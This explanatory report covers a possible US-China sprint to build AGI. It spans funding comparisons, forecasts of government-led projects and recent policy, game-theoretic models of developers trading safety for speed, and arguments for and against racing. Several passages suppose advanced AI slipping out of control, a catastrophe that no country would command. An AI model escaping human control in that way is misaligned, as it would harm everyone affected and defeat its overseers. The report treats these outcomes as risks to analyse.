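# Rushing to Build AGI: Its Effects on AI Safety, Export Controls, Immigration and Intellectual Property

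## What an AGI sprint is and where the competition stands

A sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a crash programme that commits a large share of a nation's resources to reaching AGI soon. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The usual motive is fear that a rival will get there first and gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals or dictate terms to them. In practice, the discussion concerns the United States and China, whose developers build the most capable systems. Long before anyone launches a sprint, this fear can affect how carefully developers test their systems, which chips and models a government lets companies export, which foreign researchers it admits, and what those researchers may publish.

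A race is a competition in which each side's speed depends on what it believes about the other's. Two countries can race for years without either committing a large share of its resources. A sprint, by contrast, requires only a belief that a rival exists. If the rival programme does not exist, or is much smaller than believed, the result is an imagined race. The opposite error is a missed sprint, in which a real rival programme goes unnoticed until late.

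In its older sense, superintelligence means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field, but American officials now use the word much more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasts the new label with the phrase's original meaning. The headline "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", on the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, is therefore about AI in general.

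The main ingredient both countries need is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. It comes from specialised chips, and analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to one H100 chip made by the American company Nvidia. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) takes many thousands of such chips running for weeks or months. The chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, while the training software repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, to improve its outputs. The weights hold nearly everything the model gained from training and fit on ordinary storage drives, so anyone who copies them has the model, although serving it to many users still takes a great deal of compute. Governments that want to protect a lead have to deal with both chips, which are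 bulky and come from few factories, and weights, which can cross a border over a network connection.

### How much money makes a sprint

The funding of an AGI sprint can be compared with that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon programme. Each reached about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year. An AGI budget of that share would have been about $84 billion a year in 2022 and would be about $128 billion now, with US GDP at roughly $32 trillion.

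Private companies passed this mark without a government programme. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made roughly $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres and chips for AI, and planned considerably more for 2026. The comparison is loose because some of the money pays for ordinary cloud services or buildings abroad, and many of the chips will serve customers instead of training new models. Still, a third of the total would be enough to match the Manhattan Project's share of the economy.

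In the 1960s the federal budget was a fair measure of the national effort to reach the moon, because no company was flying people there on its own. A government could begin an AGI sprint with very little spending by taking charge of chips and staff that companies already have. It could also spend heavily on AI without sprinting.

A state-led sprint is one that a government funds, directs or takes over, even if companies do the work. Money alone no longer identifies one. Better signs are whether the government decides when a model goes into training, and whether the project has first claim on chips, electricity and people. Heavy private spending leaves those decisions with executives and investors. So does ordinary industrial policy, which makes the whole industry cheaper or easier to run. For example, Trump signed two orders in July 2025, one to speed up federal permits for data centres and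 the other to promote American AI exports to allies.

The Genesis Mission, a federal programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science, is harder to label. Official descriptions compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. The comparison is mostly rhetorical, because the projects apply AI to problems such as nuclear energy and new materials and do not attempt to build AGI. The programme aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, with AI that reads the literature, proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and operates equipment. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities, from over 5,000 applications. The White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion. If the government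 spent $5 billion in a single year, it would reach about 4% of the yardstick.

### The forms a state-led sprint could take

A government that wanted to control AGI development could sign contracts with companies, partner with one of them, merge several laboratories into a central project, or nationalise. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the probabilities of these arrangements. The experts had worked at places including the Department of Defense, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

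The organisers found the available definitions of AGI too vague to forecast, so they used a threshold called AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. In principle, one could test for it by letting some teams work for ten weeks without recent AI and others for one week with the system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which is which. Participants estimated how likely it is that a government-led project builds and acquires AIR-10, supposing that someone in the United States first develops it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and also ended up with the model to deploy as it saw fit.

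The workshop lasted three hours and followed the IDEA protocol. Each person first worked alone to give an estimate and reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, studied historical data, debated, and estimated again. The organisers averaged the final estimates without pressing for consensus. The average was 34%, which breaks down as follows.

| Form of project | How the work would run | Probability |
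|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, private or public, in one centralised project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company willingly signs a contract or enters a public-private partnership, and builds the system itself | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One laboratory that the government owns or manages does everything | 4% |
| Nationalisation | A private laboratory starts the project and a government laboratory takes it over and finishes it | 4% |
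| Legal compulsion | The government uses its legal powers to force one company to build the system | 3% |

Participants favoured the gentler arrangements for practical reasons. With a consortium, the government would not have to pick a winner among several strong companies, and it might need coordination more than new money from Congress. A contractor would get funding and perhaps some legal protection, and might sign partly because it feared harsher measures later. Government laboratories are far behind the companies in compute and even further behind in talent, and nationalisation could drive employees to resign. But five participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced capabilities, which is the situation most advocates of a sprint have in mind. The group gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would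 control a government-led project if it succeeded.

The historical data pointed to a higher figure. The organisers collected 35 American innovations in five overlapping categories and checked which ones a government-led project had produced. The share ranged from 23% for past advances in AI to 78% for megaprojects, and weighting all five categories equally gave 59% for AIR-10. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates only slightly after seeing these numbers. They expected the government to prefer a supporting role, to move too slowly if AIR-10 came within a few years, or to acquire a powerful system only once a company had finished it.

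That last possibility falls outside the strict definition, so 34% understates the chance that the government ends up holding such a system. The estimate is also uncertain. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and discussion barely changed anyone's estimate. The workshop also took place before 2026, when the US government became much more involved with the leading developers. The workshop does support the ranking, however. If the US government leads a project, it will probably do so through the companies and by agreement.

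### The Commission's proposal and what followed

The best-known official call for a sprint came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* first recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes something close to superintelligence.

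The recommendation proposed two steps. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that ranks defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. Together, these steps would provide the money and priority access to resources that a sprint needs, while companies did the building. The recommendation gave no budget or deadline. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote does not show how strongly each member felt about this one.

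The proposal arrived in a receptive city. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, it described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies. Washington has since adopted the language of a race, but the initiatives on its own website include no programme to build AGI. It has moved closer to the companies by other means:

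- In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified military networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security.
- In June came two directives on AI security and military use, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". Trump also told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, as R&D World reported.
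- In September the White House presented an accord with the industry, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, describes the vice president praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation.
- In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported.

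The Force is the closest thing so far to a central office for the competition. Trump did not say at the launch what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It started work that month with a 120-day deadline and told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Collecting incident reports is closer to supervising AI laboratories than to building AI. None of these measures puts the government in charge of building a frontier model, though an ownership stake with voting rights would be a step in that direction.

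### American and Chinese developers in late 2026

American companies have the most capable public models, and Chinese companies are a few months behind. Most estimates of that distance use the gap between closed and open models as a rough measure of the gap between the two countries. The leading American developers keep their models closed, which means they keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. The leading Chinese developers release many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the timeline of important open-weight releases that Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, showed to a Harvard class, every entry from February to August 2026 is Chinese.

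The most recent estimate, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high as each major open-weight model on an index of AI capabilities. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models. China's best open-weight model was thus about three months behind the best closed models and about three months ahead of its American counterpart.

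This lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Earlier releases do not show a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. The measured lag depends more on the choice of test than on the index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers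 can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide to general ability. This evidence puts three months near the low end of the plausible range.

All these figures describe publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company or government that wanted to conceal its progress would not release its best system. The scores also do not show how much compute each country could bring to a sprint. A lag of three to ten months in public models does not show whether China is running a crash programme.

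## Why developers and governments rush: the formal models

A developer can want the whole field to slow down and still go as fast as it can. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also preferred that outcome but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard.

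Researchers usually use game theory to study why developers and governments rush. A game has players, the choices open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player. A model of this kind can show which beliefs about danger and reward would make rushing a reasonable decision, but it cannot show how likely an AI catastrophe is, because the modellers choose the payoffs.

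### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions matter.

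A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

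Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by 1/μ per unit of safety given up, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the gain, *se*/μ, equals the loss, 1/*n*. This gives *s* = μ/(*en*) and a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. Extra rivals raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster.

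If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's margin in capability over the runner-up. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just under *s* − Δ to overtake, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from staying second is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is how much less it values another team's safe win than its own. The runner-up does better by overtaking as long as *es* is greater than Δ, so the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/*e* to protect its position. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

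There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout, and adding teams usually raises it. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

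Surprisingly, ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell when a small cut in safety would win the race. But the model's weakest assumption is that each team sets its level of safety only once. Real developers can watch each other for years and respond. In a one-time choice, a team can use what it knows about a rival only to calculate how much safety to give up, and it cannot learn that the rival is slowing down.

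### When accelerating is the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a simpler game between two governments. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and the accelerated pace gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

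Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of 10 or 2 and so expects 6. If one accelerates and the cost is 1, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7, while the cautious country expects 3. If both accelerate, their chances are even again and each expects 5. The table compares this with the same game with a cost of 3.

| Choices | Expected payoffs if the cost is 1 | Expected payoffs if the cost is 3 |
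|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is cautious, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back gives little assurance because each side gains by breaking it.

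When the cost is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5, less than the 6 it would get if both held back, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration remains one too, because a country facing an accelerating rival gets 3 by accelerating and only 1 by holding back. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but with these payoffs, each will hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will.

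In general, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The gain here is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so restraint becomes stable when greater danger raises *c* to 2. With *c* still at 1, restraint would also become stable if the loser's benefit rose from 2 to 7, or if rules left a cautious country with a 40% chance of winning.

The harm *c* doesn't affect the choice of a country whose rival is already accelerating, because the country suffers it either way. This result depends on the model's weakest assumption, that two reckless programmes are no more dangerous than one. Suppose one accelerating country lowers everyone's payoff by 3 and two lower it by 6. A country whose rival accelerates then gets 0 by joining the race and 1 by staying out, so mutual acceleration is no longer an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among those that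 future work could change. It deserves more attention than the others because researchers could investigate whether a second hurried programme adds much danger, which is partly a technical question.

In a longer version of the game, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*, and until it arrives the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Restraint is stable when

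(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

where *C* is a country's return per round when both are cautious and *F* is its return when it alone accelerates. In the example with a cost of 1, the bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, caution has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. A belief that AGI is near therefore makes restraint harder to sustain. It is doubtful that caution earns more at all, since a company that releases better models sooner usually gains customers. Countries that remember past moves have another option, which is to threaten permanent acceleration if the other side defects. Then it can be enough that mutual caution earns more than mutual acceleration, provided that AGI is probably far off and each side can detect cheating.

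*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models a game in which a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. In this game, the pause is stable if the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. The threshold is 50% if the two are equally large, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause can't lose to a rival that has paused. That loss does affect how much assurance the country needs before it pauses.

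Real rivals are seldom equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, in some cases both would pause if they trusted each other. In others, the frontrunner prefers to pause while the laggard races, hoping to overtake, an outcome that the symmetric games lack. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, because racing might win nothing.

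### Racing towards something not worth having

Competition can also lead every company to race towards a technology that each expects to do it more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. The winner gets a large prize if doom is avoided, but doom harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

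When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. At some number of firms, called the critical market size, the risk becomes so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but the firms still race.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the other firms, and doom is worth −20 to every firm. At a 20% risk of doom, reaching AGI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the winner. At 40% it is worth −2, and every firm would rather that nobody built it. But if a firm drops out and a rival builds AGI instead, the firm still faces a 40% risk of losing 20, which is worth −8. Since −2 is better than −8, it stays in. With these payoffs, the critical market size is the number of firms at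 which competition pushes the risk past one third. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Giving each firm more money and chips always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the critical size. Below it, the risk falls, because firms that expect to gain from AGI spend part of the increase on safety. Above it, the risk rises, probably because richer rivals bring forward an event that each firm already expects to be bad, so there is less to gain from waiting and more from trying to win. A limit on compute could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms and lower it in a crowded one. A government that does not know whether its market is above or below the critical size cannot be sure that a subsidy or a restriction will help.

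This model's weakest assumption is that each dollar goes to either speed or safety, when some work serves both. Better methods for making an AI system follow instructions, for example, make it more useful and easier to control. If much of the spending is like this, competition is less dangerous than the model implies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts to quantify a race between companies. In its model, three laboratories choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The common rule also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

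Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the intensity of competition so that laboratories choose to race that fast. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, not a prediction. Laboratories' impatience and their disregard for the danger to others together account for less than a tenth of the incentive needed to race at that speed, so the contest for first place has to account for the rest. The accord that the White House presented in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in this model it does not slow the race.

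### Why a shared catastrophe can drop out of the decision

It seems obvious that a large enough catastrophe would deter everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Two states are close to having AGI, and each decides whether to deploy it or let the other go first. AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. If it is unsafe, both states suffer ruin worth −*D*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are:

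- **Leader:** (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead or follow. The difference is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, so the state deploys when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

Suppose AGI is worth 20 to the leader and nothing to the follower, and deploying it costs 8. It has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of causing ruin, which is a loss of 100 for each state. Leading is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12, and following is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Both are worse than the zero each state would get if nobody deployed, but leading is better than following by 8. If ruin were ten times as bad, leading would be worth −192 and following −200, so leading would still be better by 8.

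Tan calls the range of AGI values in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, competing states deploy once AGI is worth 10, while a state with no rival would wait until it was worth 35, and a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until 60. Greater danger widens the region because it raises the value at which deployment would make sense but doesn't change the value at which competitors deploy.

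If each state also believes that its own safety work is better, greater danger speeds up the race. If a state thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%, the advantage of going first is 28 when ruin means a loss of 100, and 208 when it means a loss of 1,000. The state that worries most about catastrophe therefore has the strongest reason to rush, so Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow anyone down unless it led governments to change the payoffs. One such change is to require whoever deploys first to post collateral, which it forfeits if its system lacks an independent safety certificate. To correct the incentive fully, the collateral would have to be twice the loss from ruin, which nobody could pay if the ruin were global. Another change is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 42% of the value would raise the point of deployment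 to the planner's 60.

The cancellation depends on the questionable assumption that if one state waits, its rival will certainly deploy, at the same moment and with the same chance of ruin. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the rival waits too, in which case both get zero. Waiting is then worth −10 in the first example, which is better than −12 for deploying. With ruin at 1,000, waiting is worth −100 and deploying −192, so a worse catastrophe now gives a stronger reason to wait. The rival might also use the extra time for safety work, which would make waiting better still.

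This largely reconciles Tan with the RAND game. Tan describes that game as a choice made before the race begins, and the suicide region as a choice made once the rival's acceleration is taken as given. In the RAND game, too, the risk of catastrophe no longer affects the choice of a country whose rival is already accelerating. Fear of catastrophe can prevent a race in both models, but only while each side still thinks the other might hold back.

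### Where the models disagree

#### Fewer competitors

Armstrong's group, Bueno de Mesquita's group and Gan mostly find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. A year before the Bueno de Mesquita paper, one of its co-authors reached the opposite conclusion for races with more than two competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how few restrictions to place on its technology. Fewer restrictions make a player stronger against the others, but if any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer is the safest case and two competitors are usually the most dangerous, but players become less reckless as more join.

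The two models disagree because only Polborn's lets a losing team cause harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team's missing precautions matter only if it wins, so cutting them adds less risk as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's model, every player uses its technology, so the least restricted version endangers everyone whether or not its owner wins. The danger from recklessness therefore stays high as players are added, while the reward falls, because a slight advantage rarely decides the winner in a large field. The reward is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This expression equals 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

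The difference matters for policy. If the US government led an AGI project, the forecasters described earlier thought it would most likely be a consortium of companies. Such a merger would end much of the racing among American laboratories, an outcome most of the models favour. It could also leave one American project facing one Chinese project, which is Polborn's worst case. The conflict is hard to settle in general because both descriptions of the danger are plausible. The risk depends on the winner's precautions if the first AGI quickly ends the competition, but on the least careful developer if several dangerous systems operate side by side.

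The models also differ on how much one developer's caution would slow the others. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita's model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down. In Gan's calibration, rivals slow down only partially, and one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. Polborn's model is more pessimistic still, because the player that most wants to win determines how much restraint is possible. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would have stopped if the chance of the bomb destroying the earth were above about three in a million. By Polborn's logic, such a limit would not reduce the danger if a competitor accepted a higher one.

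#### More information

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a race can end if firms can see their rivals stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, and each decides when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes only a limited distance, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain.

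These results concern different facts about a rival. A team that knows how capable its rival is can tell how much safety it must give up to win, whereas a team that knows its rival has stopped loses a reason to continue. Governments that want to prevent a race should therefore care more about verifying conduct, such as whether a large training run is under way, than about publishing capability rankings. However, Fudenberg and Koh show that faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In their model, every equilibrium ends in disaster if a firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race early on, when it shows that the rival is far from AGI, but to provoke a dash near the end, when it shows that the rival is close.

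New capabilities also become visible later in practice than in the simplest models, because laboratories use their best systems internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this delay. Gan has the most hopeful result about openness. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research adds, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But actual releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

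### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country or company as one decision-maker with one set of payoffs. But an official may gain from a sprint that harms the country, for example by getting a larger budget, and a president may care more about being ahead before an election than about risks ten years away. The games also leave out voters. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. If that opinion affected elections, American leaders would have more to lose by accelerating, even if the technology stayed the same. Chinese leaders might not, and the symmetric games cannot represent that difference.

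The models also take the size of the prize as given, but it is disputed whether the first AGI would bring a decisive advantage. If a second mover could catch up easily, the gap between *A* and *B* would be smaller and there would be less reason to hurry.

Misperception is the most serious omission for governments. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. If one government in the worked game believes the cost of accelerating is 3 and the other believes it is 1, the less worried government accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do. If the more worried government understands this, it accelerates too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint.

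A mistake about the rival's conduct can do the same even if both governments correctly believe that the cost is 3. Each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. But if one wrongly concludes that its rival has begun to sprint, its best reply is to sprint too. The rival then sees a real sprint, and its best reply is also to sprint.

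## The case for sprinting and the case against it

The public case for a sprint recommends starting even before a rival has visibly begun one, because of what the winner would gain. Most versions go back to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a series of essays in June 2024. The geopolitical argument is in *Situational Awareness*' chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has five premises:

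1. AGI, or the superintelligence that soon follows it, gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first.
2. A rival is racing towards it or soon will be.
3. The rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
4. Sprinting improves the odds of winning.
5. The winner can control what it builds.

Only some of those who accept these premises want a crash programme. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from an American policy group, calls for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) defends most of the premises but instead recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and more exports of American AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

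### Whether AGI gives a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner expects AGI to automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could then compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared positions, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very fast.

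Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so a decisive advantage over it would require a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones, and mass-produce missile interceptors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Fearon makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays that Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre, commissioned with RAND. The defender also has the easier task. A few surviving warheads can deter an attack, so the attacker must find or intercept nearly all of them.

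Being first may also matter less than being far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that a country at level 30 of AI capability might dominate one at level 15 even if no single step between them is decisive. A long lead is hard to keep, because a rival can steal model weights or sabotage data centres. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

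Advocates can reply that AI that speeds up AI research would turn a small lead into a large one. This is possible, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rapid progress also makes it more likely that nobody controls the result, in which case no country has the advantage.

Much of this dispute is about whether AGI would shift power suddenly or gradually. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing depends on a sudden shift. If capabilities grow gradually, other states can develop similar systems and keep rough parity, or notice that they are losing while they can still interfere. AGI that falls short of superintelligence might also benefit the country that uses it best across its economy more than the country that builds it first.

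Several policy researchers lean towards the gradual view, or at least avoid assuming a sudden shift. *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's study for the Center for a New American Security, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. On that approach, building AGI first does not settle the contest. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* says the threshold for AGI may be unknowable and expects advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether or not anyone crosses it. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if larger models keep improving at a predictable rate, but that this is not guaranteed. Even Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line.

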